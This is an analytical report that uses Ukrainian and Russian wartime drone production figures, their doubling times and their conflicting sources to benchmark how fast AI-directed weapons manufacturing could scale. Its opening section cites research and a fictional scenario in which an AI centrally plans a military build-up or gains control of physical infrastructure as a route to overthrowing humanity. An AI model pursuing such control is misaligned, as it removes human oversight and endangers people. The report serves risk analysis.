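# Wartime Drone Production as a Benchmark for AI-Directed Weapons Manufacturing

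## What is being compared, and the terms needed

A drone is an aircraft with no crew on board. A pilot steers it from a distance, or it follows a preprogrammed route. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, both countries have come to depend on drones and now build them at home in very large numbers. Ukraine's growth is easier to follow because its officials announce totals. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026* (2026) lists 800,000 drones for 2023, 2.2 million for 2024 and at least 4 million for 2025, and reports a government plan for 7 million in 2026. In November 2026, Ukraine still expected to make about 7 million that year, according to Meduza's *Why Ukraine’s defense industry may have hit a ceiling* (2026).

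Writers on AI risk treat this growth as a benchmark. They ask how fast weapons could accumulate if an AI system directed the work or ran the factories itself, given how fast ordinary managers and workers raised output in the middle of a war. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note on what happens to industry once AI and robots can replace human labour, explains that the speed matters because a country that led in AI and robotics could quickly gain a decisive military advantage, and because many of the routes by which an AI might overthrow humanity involve its control of new physical infrastructure.

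*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for the research institute Epoch AI, uses the drone build-up and Second World War mobilisations to estimate how fast robot output could grow after a sudden jump in demand. It assumes that humans do all the engineering, management and factory work, and it mostly leaves out robots that build robots, so its estimate is a human baseline. AI 2027, a fictional but detailed scenario of the arrival of superintelligent AI, includes a military build-up centrally planned by an AI and compares it with the wartime conversion of car factories to make planes and tanks. Forethought starts from peacetime economics instead, chiefly from how much a factory produces each year relative to the value of its machinery.

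### The classes of drone

An annual total such as 7 million includes machines that have little in common. The most numerous class is the FPV ("first-person view") drone, a small aircraft with several rotors that one soldier can carry. The pilot wears a headset showing live video from the drone's camera and, in this war, usually flies it into the target. Just Security's *How Ukraine Became a Drone Superpower* puts the price at $300 to $400.

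A long-range attack drone is a small fixed-wing aeroplane that flies hundreds of kilometres and explodes on hitting a target such as a refinery, an ammunition depot or a power station. The best-known design is the Iranian Shahed, which weighs around 200 kilograms. Russia builds its own versions under the name Geran. Just Security puts the price at "as much as $50,000", while UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian government outlet, puts it at upwards of $100,000. According to official accounts, Ukraine's long-range models can fly more than 2,000 kilometres. Just Security puts the top price of Ukrainian drones at $400,000.

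Decoys are cheap drones, usually without a warhead, that fly alongside attack drones so that defenders waste ammunition and attention on them. A good decoy looks like an attack drone on radar, which makes it harder to estimate Russian production from the number of drones in the sky.

An interceptor drone is a small, fast drone that targets other drones. Ukraine developed them because it could not afford to fire a missile at every Shahed drone. According to Just Security, one Ukrainian model, the Sting, costs about $2,500, while an American Patriot interceptor missile costs more than $3 million. UNITED24 Media gives a range of $3,000 to $5,000 for interceptor drones in general.

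The national totals also include reconnaissance drones, bombers that drop explosives and return, and "middle-strike" drones, which Ukraine's defence ministry buys to attack supply lines, command posts and enemy drone crews.

The combined total of all these mostly tracks FPV drones. Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026) put Ukraine's average output of long-range drones at 300 a day in August 2026, or about 110,000 a year at that rate. Ukraine's army received 3 million FPV drones in 2025, so the long-range drones would be under 4 per cent of the two combined. At $50,000 each, however, they would cost about $5.5 billion, against roughly $1 billion for the FPV drones. Doubling long-range output would cost about another $5.5 billion but raise the total by less than 4 per cent.

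The classes also have different suppliers. *Game of drones*, an analysis by the Polish state research centre OSW, breaks down Ukraine's 2024 imports of finished drones by take-off weight. China made 98 per cent of the drones weighing up to 7 kilograms, around 32 per cent of those between 7 and 25 kilograms, and 9.5 per cent of those that were heavier. A cut in Chinese exports would therefore affect light drones most, and growth figures for light drones are a poor guide to how fast a country could increase production of heavy ones.

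Officials measure each class differently, so their figures cannot be added together. *Ukrainian Defense Industry* (2026), from the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine, gives annual production capacity for FPV drones (more than 8 million), units made in 2025 for interceptors (100,000), and capacity in dollars for long-range strike ($25 billion).

### Capacity, orders, deliveries and use

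Capacity is what factories say they could make if fully funded and supplied, and output is what they finish. Orders are the drones a buyer has contracted for, deliveries are those the armed forces have received, and use is what they launch. Output is usually below capacity but above deliveries, because some finished drones go to volunteer groups, export customers or warehouses.

Capacity can far exceed deliveries. Ukraine's official FPV capacity at the start of 2026 was more than 8 million a year, while its Ministry of Defence counted a record 3 million FPV drones received in 2025. Part of the gap is due to timing, because capacity grew throughout 2025. In June, the then defence minister, Rustem Umerov, had put it at only 4 million drones a year, according to Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian manufacturers able to produce 4 million drones per year, Umerov says*. The rest is largely due to limited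 funding. RBC-Ukraine's *Заводы за 0 гривен. Станет ли украинский DefenseTech арсеналом Европы* reports that the arms industry could produce $50–55 billion worth of goods a year but the state budget can buy only $12–15 billion worth, and that up to 50 per cent of capacity is unused in some product categories. Capacity figures also come from manufacturers, who have a reason to overstate them when hoping for a contract.

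Politicians and headline writers often substitute one of these quantities for another. In July 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky said that Ukraine makes 10 million drones a year and aims for 20 million, and *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026) reported the claim as production. RBC-Ukraine gives the same two numbers, from the digital ministry, as FPV capacity and puts actual output of combat drones at 4 to 5 million a year, so Zelensky was very probably quoting capacity.

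In October 2026, Ukraine's defence ministry announced that its purchasing agency's drone orders were running at 5.5 times their level of a year earlier, and that deliveries had risen almost 3.7 times. Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026) presents the deliveries figure as growth in production. Neither number measures production, and 3.7 times as many is a rise of 270 per cent, not 370. UA.NEWS's *The Ukrainian Ministry of Defense has increased its drone purchases by 300%* adds that the 5.5 covers drones of all types over the past few months, whereas FPV contracts signed so far in 2026 exceeded those of the whole of 2025 by 54 per cent. The same statement therefore gives growth of about 1.5, 3.7 or 5.5 times, depending on whether the measure is FPV contracts, deliveries or recent orders of all types.

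Orders can understate or overstate a year's production. OSW counts 1.6 million drones under government contract in 2024, when Ukraine made about 2.2 million, and volunteers and individual units buy drones outside the central contracts. Orders can also run ahead of production, since drones contracted in December may not be made until the following summer.

Battlefield use is an imperfect guide to industrial output. OSW estimates that a brigade uses several hundred FPV drones a month but needs around 2,500, so the low figure reflects a shortage of drones rather than a lack of targets. Some brigades rework up to half of the drones they receive before flying them, according to Just Security. OSW also estimates that 60 to 80 per cent of FPV attacks fail to destroy their target, largely because of armour and radio jamming, so three million delivered drones would destroy far fewer than three million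 targets.

For a comparison with AI, why output fell short of capacity matters more than by how much. If money was the limit, better planning would have helped little, a larger budget would have helped a great deal, and the wartime record understates what the same people could have built. If the limit was a lack of skilled staff, AI might have eased the shortage. Meduza, relaying reporting by The Wall Street Journal, lists both as limits on Ukrainian industry, along with Russian strikes. The strikes also make it harder to find space for new production, because owners do not want their buildings to become targets.

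### Annual multiplier and doubling time

The annual multiplier is one year's output divided by the previous year's. A multiplier of 1 means no growth and a multiplier of 2 means that output doubled. The doubling time expresses the same growth in months:

doubling time in months = 12 / log₂(annual multiplier)

The formula follows from the assumption of steady growth. If output grows by a factor of *m* every year, it is *m*ᵗ times as large after *t* years. It has doubled when *m*ᵗ = 2, which happens after 1/log₂ *m* years, or 12/log₂ *m* months. For example, a hypothetical workshop that makes 10,000 drones in its first year and 30,000 in its second has a multiplier of 3. Since log₂ 3 is about 1.58, its doubling time is about 7.6 months.

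A year-over-year multiplier is meaningful only if the figures for both years measure the same thing. Dividing Ukraine's FPV capacity at the start of 2026 by its FPV deliveries in 2025 would give a multiplier of about 2.7, but that number would not describe any actual change in production. Dividing one year's total for all drones by the previous year's FPV total has the same problem.

A very small starting figure also makes a growth multiplier unreliable. Meduza puts Ukraine's drone output in 2022 at "a few hundred", while Just Security gives 3,000 to 5,000 for FPV drones alone. These figures differ by a factor of about ten, so any multiplier that starts from 2022 is uncertain by about as much. Denain and Rivière raise the same concern about humanoid robots, since going from a few hundred machines to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million. Growth from 2023 onwards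 is a sounder basis for Ukraine, though the multiplier is smaller.

A doubling time can also describe a stock instead of a yearly flow. Forethought defines the robot doubling time as the time it takes to double the number of robots, and other machines that do physical work, in the world. Robots that work in robot factories help make more robots, so each doubling can help bring about the next. An FPV drone flies once and doesn't help make another. Drone output doubles because someone pays for more workers, benches and parts. Two industries with the same doubling time over three years could therefore have very different prospects for growth in the fourth.

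### Three forms of AI-directed manufacturing

"AI-directed manufacturing" means production that AI plans and supervises, whether people or machines do the physical work. The term covers three arrangements, and wartime drone output is much more relevant to some of them than to others.

In the mildest case, AI plans and human workers build. Forethought describes workers wearing phones or other sensors so that an AI can watch what they do, advise them in real time, improve processes across a whole factory and coordinate large projects. AI 2027 describes a more extreme version, in which a superintelligence uses smartphones and augmented-reality glasses to instruct people in every detail of factory construction, while talking to every supplier at once. Ukraine's record is closest to this case. The workers, buildings and parts would be the same and only the management would change, so one can at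 least ask which wartime delays came from bad planning and which from shortages of parts such as motors.

The next arrangement is a plant in which AI runs the machines that do the physical work, with few or no people on the floor. Such a plant usually still gets its machines from human suppliers. Drone workshops are a weaker guide here because many expanded by hand assembly. OSW describes private initiatives in makeshift home workshops, which can multiply quickly with willing people and no production line. An automated plant needs equipment that engineers must first order, install and test.

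In the most far-reaching arrangement, robots build more robots and the factories that make them. Forethought specifies that a whole array of machines, spread over many factories, would together reproduce the array, rather than any single robot copying itself. (Its list of stages continues to nanotechnology, for which drone production provides no evidence.) Wartime figures cannot show how fast machines could reproduce in this way, because a drone industry has no such feedback loop. They can show how quickly supplies of parts and materials respond to a surge in demand, and a robot economy would need those too.

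None of the three exists today in complete form. Manufacturers already use software, some of it AI, to schedule work and inspect parts, and highly automated factories have run for decades, but people decide what the factories make and step in when production stops. In May 2025, Forethought described production as the work of humans and specialised robots, ultimately under human direction. Denain and Rivière reported in April 2026 that robotic arms already help to manufacture other robots, but that most humanoid robots cannot yet do much useful work and buyers want them mainly for research or marketing.

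## Small attack drones: what governments and makers report

Nearly all figures for Ukrainian drone output come from ministries, the defence council or the manufacturers, and wartime secrecy hides most of the contracts that could confirm them. OSW reports that the government signed drone contracts worth 114 billion hryvnias in 2024 but placed only 15.4 billion of that through public tenders. Outsiders cannot add up the orders, so they have to rely on announced totals, and there are several of these for most years.

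### Ukrainian totals from 2022 to 2026

The most commonly quoted figure for Ukraine's drone production in 2022 is 3,000 to 5,000. Just Security applies it to FPV drones alone, but it matches the result of a study by the Kyiv School of Economics and Brave1, the Ukrainian state's defence-technology cluster, which counted drones of every kind, according to Kabachynskyi's *Ukraine Now Set to Produce 4 Million Drones Annually*. The former Ministry of Strategic Industries counted only 1,200 because it included only models that the state had approved for service. Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukrainian companies produce 1.7 mln drones in 2024 against 1,200 in 2022* (2025) takes that count from the research group StateWatch, which drew on the ministry's own report. The government's Army of Drones programme bought only 500 FPV drones in 2022 and about 100,000 in 2023, according to Ukrinform's *More than 300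 thousand UAVs contracted last year under 'Army of Drones'* (2024).

Estimates for 2023 differ the most, which matters because most growth calculations start there. Kabachynskyi gives 300,000 as that year's output. 112.ua's *This year Ukraine increased drone production tenfold* (2024) takes the same number from the same study, but quotes the digital ministry describing it as capacity. The number looks too low for either output or capacity, since the Ministry of Strategic Industries counted 415,030 approved drones made that year. Georgetown Security Studies Review charts 600,000 small drones, and Euromaidan Press gives 800,000 of all kinds. Part of the spread arises because the 415,030 count leaves out drones ordered by charities, military units and city councils, at a time when volunteers were supplying much of the front. It is unclear whether those orders were large enough to explain the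 gap of nearly 400,000 between that count and the Euromaidan Press figure.

The 2024 figures are more consistent. LB.ua's *Defence Ministry* (2024) reports that the defence ministry had received 1.28 million drones by late October and expected another 366,940 by the end of the year. That makes about 1.65 million, close to the 1.7 million approved drones that the Ministry of Strategic Industries counted. The commonly cited total of 2.2 million leaves about half a million for volunteers, individual units, and bodies that buy separately, such as the National Guard and the Security Service. Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian drones made up over 96% of UAVs military used in 2024* (2024) reports that Umerov, then defence minister, put FPV output alone at over 1.5 million.

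Umerov also claimed that 96.2 per cent of the drones the military used in 2024 were Ukrainian-made, which can be roughly checked against customs data. OSW found that Ukraine imported nearly 600,000 finished light drones from China that year. If Ukraine made 2.2 million drones and every import went to the front, the domestic share would be about 79 per cent. Some imports probably went to civilian buyers, and Umerov may not have counted volunteers' purchases. Even so, the front probably relied on finished Chinese drones more than his figure implies.

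The armed forces received 3 million FPV drones in 2025, nearly 2.5 times the previous year's number, which implies about 1.2 million in 2024. According to Euromaidan Press' *Battlefield math is changing in Ukraine* (2025), 2.4 million of these 3 million came through the ministry's Defence Procurement Agency. Euromaidan Press reports at least 4 million drones of all kinds, and OSW expected more than 4.5 million.

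Deputy defence minister Serhii Boiev announced the plan to make 7 million drones in 2026 while asking partner countries for $60 billion in aid, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Produce Over 7 Million Drones in 2026*. During the year, TechRadar's *'More than any other country in the world'* (2026) reported independent analysts' estimates that Ukraine was on track for 5 to 6 million. In November, UA.NEWS' *Ukraine Will Produce Hundreds of Neptune Missiles and Seven Million Drones*, citing The Wall Street Journal, still put the year's production at about 7 million.

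Higher figures for 2026 have weaker support. UA.NEWS' *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026) bases its figure of 8 to 9 million on an interview with Yegor Firsov, a serviceman and former member of parliament. He doesn't speak for the ministry, and his number is close to the official FPV capacity, so he may have been repeating that figure. TechRadar's *Ukraine confirms it will produce 10 million drones in 2026* (2026) describes Zelensky's 10 million as production in the headline but capacity in the text.

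| Period | Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1,200 | State-approved models made in Ukraine | Interfax-Ukraine |
| 2022 | 3,000–5,000 | All kinds made in Ukraine | Kabachynskyi |
| 2023 | 300,000 | All kinds; output or capacity, depending on the source | Kabachynskyi; 112.ua |
| 2023 | 415,030 | State-approved models made in Ukraine | Interfax-Ukraine |
| 2023 | 800,000 | All kinds made in Ukraine | Euromaidan Press |
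| 2024 | about 1.2 million | FPV deliveries, worked back from the 2025 figure | Euromaidan Press |
| 2024 | over 1.5 million | FPV drones made | Kyiv Independent |
| 2024 | 1.7 million | State-approved models made in Ukraine | Interfax-Ukraine |
| 2024 | 2.2 million | All kinds made in Ukraine | Euromaidan Press |
| 2025 | 3 million | FPV deliveries | Euromaidan Press |
| 2025 | at least 4 million | All kinds made in Ukraine | Euromaidan Press |
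| January 2026 | over 8 million a year | FPV capacity | National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine |
| July 2026 | 10 million a year | Very probably capacity, though Zelensky called it production | Struck-Feshchenko |
| 2026, estimate during the year | 5–6 million | Aerial and naval drones | TechRadar |
| 2026, as of November | about 7 million | All kinds, expected for the full year | UA.NEWS |
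| 2026, as of November | 8–9 million | FPV drones, according to one serviceman | UA.NEWS |

These figures are often relabeled when they are repeated. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine becomes world's leading FPV drone producer* presents the total of 2.2 million drones of all kinds as FPV drones, following a speech by a manufacturer who sits on the board of an arms-industry association. Umerov's own figure for FPV drones was about a third lower.

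### How fast output doubled

Euromaidan Press' totals for all drones are the most convenient series, because they cover several years with roughly the same definition. From 2023 to 2024, output rose from 0.8 to 2.2 million, a multiplier of 2.75. Since log₂ 2.75 is about 1.46, the doubling time was 12/1.46, or about 8.2 months. From 2024 to 2025 the multiplier was 4/2.2, or 1.82, which gives 13.9 months. Other series give different answers:

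| Series | Period | Change | Multiplier | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All drones made | 2023–24 | 0.8 to 2.2 million | 2.75 | 8.2 months |
| All drones made | 2024–25 | 2.2 to 4 million | 1.82 | 13.9 months |
| All drones made, if Ukraine makes 7 million in 2026 | 2025–26 | 4 to 7 million | 1.75 | 14.9 months |
| State-approved models made | 2023–24 | 0.415 to 1.7 million | 4.1 | 5.9 months |
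| FPV deliveries | 2024–25 | 1.2 to 3 million | 2.5 | 9.1 months |
| Stated capacity | 2023–24 | 0.3 to 4 million | 13.3 | 3.2 months |
| Value of aircraft sold, in hryvnias | 2023–24 | 23.6 to 42.9 billion | 1.82 | 13.9 months |

The capacity row deserves little weight, because its starting figure is below what Ukraine actually made in 2023. The approved-models row rose faster than production, because drones that makers were already building entered the count as the state certified more designs. The doubling time for 2024–25 is an upper limit, since Ukraine made "at least" 4 million drones in 2025. Using OSW's figure of 4.5 million shortens it to 11.6 months. The analysts' estimate of 5 to 6 million drones in 2026 would lengthen the doubling time to between 20 and 37 months.

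The value of Ukrainian makers' aircraft sales, which OSW takes from official statistics, grew much more slowly than the number of drones. Between 2022 and 2023 the number of drones rose at least sixtyfold, comparing the highest figure for 2022 with the lowest for 2023, while sales rose from 14.1 to 23.6 billion hryvnias, a factor of 1.7. The sales figures include crewed aircraft, which explains some of the difference. Most of it is probably because makers turned from a few expensive reconnaissance aircraft to very many FPV drones at a few hundred dollars each. Sales value is therefore the better measure of how much more work and material the industry took on, while the drone count better indicates how many drones soldiers could expect.

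Annual totals also hide when growth happened. Ukraine made about 200,000 FPV drones in January and February 2024, or 100,000 a month, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's drone production reached 200,000 FPV units in early 2024* (2024). If the whole year's output was 1.5 million, the other ten months averaged 130,000. Army of Drones bought only 100,000 in all of 2023. Volunteers bought others, so the comparison is loose, but monthly output seems to have jumped around the turn of the year and then grown by about a third. A constant doubling time describes that pattern badly. The jump came while Ukraine was short of artillery shells and soon after Zelensky promised a million drones for 2024.

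### The defence ministry's figures for October 2026

The ministry's October 2026 statement gave growth rates but no unit totals. According to UA.NEWS, the ministry also claimed that its procurement agency had contracted for four times as many drones so far in 2026 as in all of 2025 (an increase of 300 per cent). The 3.7-fold rise in deliveries applies to FPV drones. UA.NEWS' *In 2026, DOT contracted for 300% more drones than last year* (2026) states this explicitly, and RBC-Ukraine's *Міноборони у рази збільшило поставки дронів Силам оборони* (2026), which follows the ministry's wording closely, gives the figure in its sentence about FPV drones.

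The ministry's 3.7-fold figure very probably compares deliveries with the same months of 2025. The agency delivered 2.4 million FPV drones in 2025, and 3.7 times that would be 8.9 million, more than the 7 million drones of all kinds that Ukraine expected to make in all of 2026. If half to two-thirds of the 2.4 million had arrived by early October 2025, deliveries by the same point in 2026 would be 4.4 to 5.9 million. This rough estimate suggests that the 7 million forecast is realistic and may even be low.

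Deliveries could grow faster than new FPV contracts because makers were still filling older orders. In the first seven months of 2025, the Defence Procurement Agency (2025) contracted for three times as many drones as in all of 2024, while its deliveries were just over 50% above the 2024 total.

The 300 per cent claim is harder to explain. If FPV drones made up 80 per cent of the units contracted in 2025 and rose by 54 per cent, contracts for all other kinds combined would have to rise about fourteenfold for the total to quadruple. Orders for interceptors and middle-strike drones may have grown that much, or the ministry may have measured the two increases differently. Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Drone contracts totaling more than UAH 333 billion signed for the military* (2026) puts the agency's contracts for the first half of 2026 at 333.6 billion hryvnias, only twice the amount a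 year earlier. For both announcements to be right, orders must have surged after June or the average price must have dropped sharply.

### Interceptor drones

Interceptor drones went from a design competition to mass production in under two years. Defence24's *Race for the skies* (2026) reports that in April 2024 Brave1 invited designs for a drone that could hit aircraft flying at up to 150 kilometres an hour, and that dozens of companies and volunteer groups took part. The early models were adapted FPV drones, which presumably let makers keep many of their suppliers and assembly methods.

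Deliveries of interceptor drones averaged more than 1,500 a day in December 2025 and January 2026, according to a defence ministry announcement reported in Censor.NET's *In December–January, Defense Forces received over 1,500 interceptor drones day* (2026). At that pace the armed forces would receive about 550,000 in a year. The procurement agency itself delivered almost 950 a day in December. At the higher rate, the armed forces would have received about 46,500 interceptors in December alone, nearly half of the 100,000 that Ukraine made in all of 2025. Either output rose steeply at the end of 2025, or the daily rate includes types that the annual total leaves out.

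Makers have since had to start again with a harder design because their targets have become faster. By October 2026 about half of the drones Russia was launching had jet engines, and Ukraine was shooting down only 57 per cent of the jet-powered Shahed types. Zelensky said Ukraine was testing five high-speed interceptors and expected to make about 400 of one model by the end of the month, according to Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine aims to produce up to 400 interceptor drones*. At the previous winter's rate, the armed forces received 400 ordinary interceptors in under seven hours. Zelensky blamed a shortage of engines, most of which Ukraine imports, and a lack of money. The growth rate for one design can therefore be a poor guide to the growth rate for its replacement, even when the same firms build both.

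### Finished drones and usable drones

Output figures count a drone when it leaves the workshop, whether or not it works at the front. OSW traces much of the variation in quality to the early home workshops, which left Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces operating more than 250 models with different parts and procedures. StateWatch found that the state's pilot scheme for buying drones, which began in March 2023, had unclear quality-control standards. The government began requiring certification in December 2024, but according to OSW this slowed procurement and gave officials new opportunities for corruption.

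Since March 2026 the ministry has decided what to buy using requests from units and a ranking of models by combat data. This gives makers a reason to care about combat performance as well as volume, but it doesn't produce an audited count of working drones or correct older figures. OSW reports that the accuracy of Ukrainian drones rose from 30 per cent in 2022 to 70 per cent in 2024, so the number of useful drones may have grown faster than the total. Russian countermeasures reduced the number of useful drones, and OSW cites estimates that jamming stopped up to 75 per cent of all drones, on both sides, in 2024.

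### Why makers could build more than the state ordered

Ukraine's drone factories have apparently run well below their stated capacity every year since 2024. In 2024 they made 2.2 million drones, 55 per cent of a capacity of 4 million. In 2025 they made 4 million, half of what the Ministry of Strategic Industries thought possible. In 2026, output of 7 million would be 70 per cent of the 10 million capacity, but RBC-Ukraine's estimate of 4 to 5 million combat drones would be half or less.

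The shortage of money behind this gap goes back at least to October 2024, when Michigan Public (2024) reported that Ukraine's government and private firms were producing more drones than the state could afford. Kabachynskyi also named funding as the main obstacle to growth. New firms kept adding to the industry's potential output. OSW counted 41 new aerospace companies in 2022, 132 in 2023, 183 in 2024 and 107 in the first four months of 2025. By late 2026 about 1,300 defence companies were sharing government funding, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by UA.NEWS.

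It is hard to tell how much the state set aside for drones. OSW reports a record 775 billion hryvnias, about $18.5 billion, in the 2025 budget for buying Ukrainian-made drones. The procurement agency's contracts for the first half of 2025 came to only about 167 billion hryvnias, so the larger sum may include other weapons, or the ministry may have spent it slowly.

Foreign money filled part of the gap, with international support for the defence industry reaching $6.7 billion in 2025 against a projected capacity of $55 billion for 2026, according to the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine. Some of this support follows the "Danish model", in which donor governments pay for weapons that Ukrainian firms make for Ukraine's army. Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine estimates its defense production potential to reach 60 billion in 2026* describes the scheme and a wartime ban on arms exports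 that kept makers from selling their spare capacity abroad. Zelensky ordered "controlled export" to start in November 2025, but the state did not issue its first licence to export finished combat drones to the US Army until July 2026. In October 2026, Kyiv Independent reported that Ukraine had not yet drawn 15.4 billion euros of the EU defence support available to it by the end of the year.

Short contracts made planning difficult. By late October 2024 the ministry had ordered 155,205 drones for 2025, less than a tenth of the number it had contracted for 2024. These cost about 208,000 hryvnias each, compared with 71,000 for the 2024 orders, so makers of cheap FPV drones probably had even less certainty about the coming year. A workshop without orders for January has little reason to stock up on motors in November or train another shift.

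Defence Minister Yevhen Khmara made a similar point in October 2026, saying that predictable contracts let manufacturers organise production, plan logistics and order components. The ministry has begun to offer more certainty through a pilot called "Basic Level", which guarantees some front-line units a minimum number of drones each month. It has also allowed price adjustments in contracts for drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable, because the world price of the fibre was rising quickly.

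In November 2026, industry officials told The Wall Street Journal that Ukraine's defence industry had probably reached a ceiling (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine's defense industry has likely hit a ceiling, industry officials tell WSJ*). Their judgement covers missiles as well as drones. Four days earlier, *Ukraine plans to double drone supplies, triple deep strikes* (Livingstone, 2026) described plans for further growth with European support. If the government meant to double the 7 million drones expected for 2026, it would need 14 million, more than the claimed capacity of existing factories.

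Because so much capacity was idle, Ukraine's doubling time partly reflects how quickly governments found money. With enough orders, parts and workers, the same factories might have made up to twice as many drones in 2025, if their capacity claims were accurate.

### Russia's output

Estimates of Russian FPV production differ by a factor of four or more. *Ukraine conflict* (Savage 2024), published by the defence publisher Janes, reports that Russia's defence minister, Andrei Belousov, told troops in July 2024 that industry was making nearly 4,000 FPV drones a day, or almost 1.5 million a year. Ukrainian intelligence put the Russian target for 2025 at 2 million, according to *Russia aims to produce 2 million FPV drones in 2025* (Kyiv Independent).

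In April 2026 Ukraine's General Staff announced that Russia planned to make more than 7 million FPV drones that year, 3 million more than in 2025 (RBC-Ukraine, *Russia plans millions of FPV drones this year*, 2026). This implies that Russia made over 4 million in 2025, twice the target Ukrainian intelligence had given. TechRadar, also relying on Ukrainian intelligence, puts output at 1.2 to 1.8 million drones of all kinds a year.

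Some of the gap may come from comparing a plan with actual output, or from old assessments that journalists still repeat. Both sides also had reasons to exaggerate. The General Staff thanked foreign partners for their support when it issued its warning, and a larger Russian threat strengthens the case for more support. Belousov wanted to reassure his own troops.

The General Staff also said that Ukraine was using 1.3 strike drones for every Russian one. If that ratio had held throughout 2025, when Ukraine's forces received 3 million FPV drones, Russia would have used about 2.3 million. This estimate is crude because it assumes that all strike drones were FPV drones and that Ukraine used as many as it received. But it is much closer to the intelligence target of 2 million than to the 4 million that the General Staff's own figures imply.

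Forecasts for 2027 are even more uncertain. In November 2026 Andrius Kubilius, the EU's defence commissioner, relayed Ukrainian forecasts that Russia would use about 10 million drones in 2026 and 20 million in 2027. Valeriy Romanenko, a Ukrainian aviation expert, called the 20 million "absolutely unrealistic", according to Fakti.bg's *Expert forecasts how many Russian attack drones will target Ukraine in 2027*. He said that the figure depends on which aircraft the forecast includes, and that FPV drones are hard to count because workers often assemble them from compact kits at scattered warehouses and branches. Satellite images show a good deal about the large plant that makes Geran drones, but they would be much less useful for these smaller sites.

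Russia directs drone production more centrally than Ukraine does. After an order from President Vladimir Putin in December 2022, the defence ministry published 28 instructions on mass production, parts, infrastructure and training. A British officer who worked on Ukraine's drone programme told Janes that Russia can expand quickly by concentrating on one system, without being limited by intellectual property and commercial secrecy. Such an industry would be a closer match for AI-directed manufacturing than Ukraine's 160 or more competing FPV makers, but its growth rate is much less certain. Starting from Belousov's 2024 rate, output of 2 million in 2025 would mean a doubling time of about 26 months, while 4 million would mean about 8 months.

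## Long-range attack drones: leaked contracts, satellite images and launch counts

Russia's long-range attack drones are easier to count than its FPV drones. Most of them come from two known factories, and Ukraine's air force publishes a daily tally of the drones Russia launches. Researchers can also draw on leaked contracts, satellite images and statements by Ukrainian intelligence. But these sources measure different things, and estimates for the same month can differ by a factor of two.

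### From Iranian imports to two Russian factories

Russia received its first Iranian Shaheds in August 2022, and Ukrainian forces recovered the wreckage of one near Kupiansk on 13 September. About two months later, Russian defence industry representatives travelled to Iran to finalise a $1.75 billion deal to build the drone in Russia, according to *From Shahed to Geran*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). The site was Alabuga, a special economic zone near Yelabuga in Tatarstan, about 1,000 kilometres from the Ukrainian border. Western companies had begun to leave the zone after the invasion.

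Under the deal the manufacturer, JSC Alabuga, was to supply the Russian army with 6,000 drones by September 2025. It would owe Iran a further $500 million once it had made them all, according to *Alabuga's Production Rate of Shahed 136 Drones* (Albright, Anokhin and Faragasso, 2024), published by the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group that studies weapons programmes. *A Closer Look at the Yelabuga UAV Factory* (Bermudez, Cha and Jun, 2026) describes the plan's three stages: about 600 drones delivered from Iran, about 1,300 built around airframes made at the plant, and about 4,000 with both airframes and major components made there. The Iranian drones meant Alabuga could start deliveries before it could manufacture its own.

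The second factory belongs to Kupol, a state-owned arms maker in Izhevsk. Its version of the Shahed, the Garpiya, has a foam-filled airframe and a Chinese copy of the German engine that Iran also copied. In September 2024, Reuters reported that Kupol had signed a contract with the defence ministry in early 2023 to develop the factory and had launched a prototype by mid-year. A European intelligence agency told Reuters that Kupol made several hundred Garpiyas in the second half of 2023 and around 2,000 in the first half of 2024.

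Reuters' *Chinese engines, shipped as ‘cooling units’, power Russian drones used in Ukraine* (2025) describes an internal Kupol document with a contract for more than 6,000 Garpiyas in 2025, up from 2,000 in 2024. The earlier report had put the first half of 2024 alone at 2,000. If the document is right, Kupol planned to triple its output in a year, but if it made 2,000 in six months and kept up that pace, the planned increase was only about 50 per cent. The document also recorded more than 1,500 deliveries by April 2025, which is on schedule if that means the start of the month and somewhat behind if it means the end.

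A leaked contract is good evidence of what a government wanted to buy and when, but it doesn't prove that the factory delivered. For example, a Ukrainian strike in July 2025 stopped Kupol's line for a time, which the contract could not have accounted for. Reuters' sources also asked it to withhold dates and costs, so other researchers cannot fully check its interpretation.

### Estimating production from launches

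Albright and colleagues estimated Alabuga's output by assuming that Russia launched every drone the plant made. Ukrainian tallies showed about 4,000 Shaheds launched by the end of 2023. The researchers subtracted 1,100 that Russia had launched before Alabuga began deliveries, and 600 that Iran had sent to the plant in pieces. The remaining 2,300, spread over April to December 2023, came to 256 a month, compared with a planned 148. By the end of August 2024, cumulative launches had reached 7,550, which implied an average of 444 a month for the first eight months of that year.

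Their headline estimate for 2024 is 4,700 drones a year, which they say is based on data from January to August. It is closer to the annual rate for January to July, when launches averaged about 393 a month. Launches almost doubled in August, to 790, and including that month raises the annual rate to about 5,300.

Kupol's output is a bigger problem, because the calculation does not subtract it. Kupol's Garpiya closely resembles the Shahed, so the Ukrainian tallies probably include both. They imply about 2,400 launches in the first half of 2024. If Kupol had made 2,000 of those drones, Alabuga would have made only 400, which is implausible for a plant that averaged 256 a month the year before. Either the European agency's figure was too high, as the later Kupol document suggests, or Russia stored many Garpiyas.

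This also weakens the claim that Alabuga fulfilled the 6,000-drone deal a year early. Albright and colleagues credit the plant with about 6,400 drones by the end of August 2024. Subtracting all 2,500 Garpiyas Reuters reported would leave about 3,900, still more than the roughly 3,100 the contract scheduled by then. Alabuga was therefore very probably ahead of plan, but it may not have finished the order until later.

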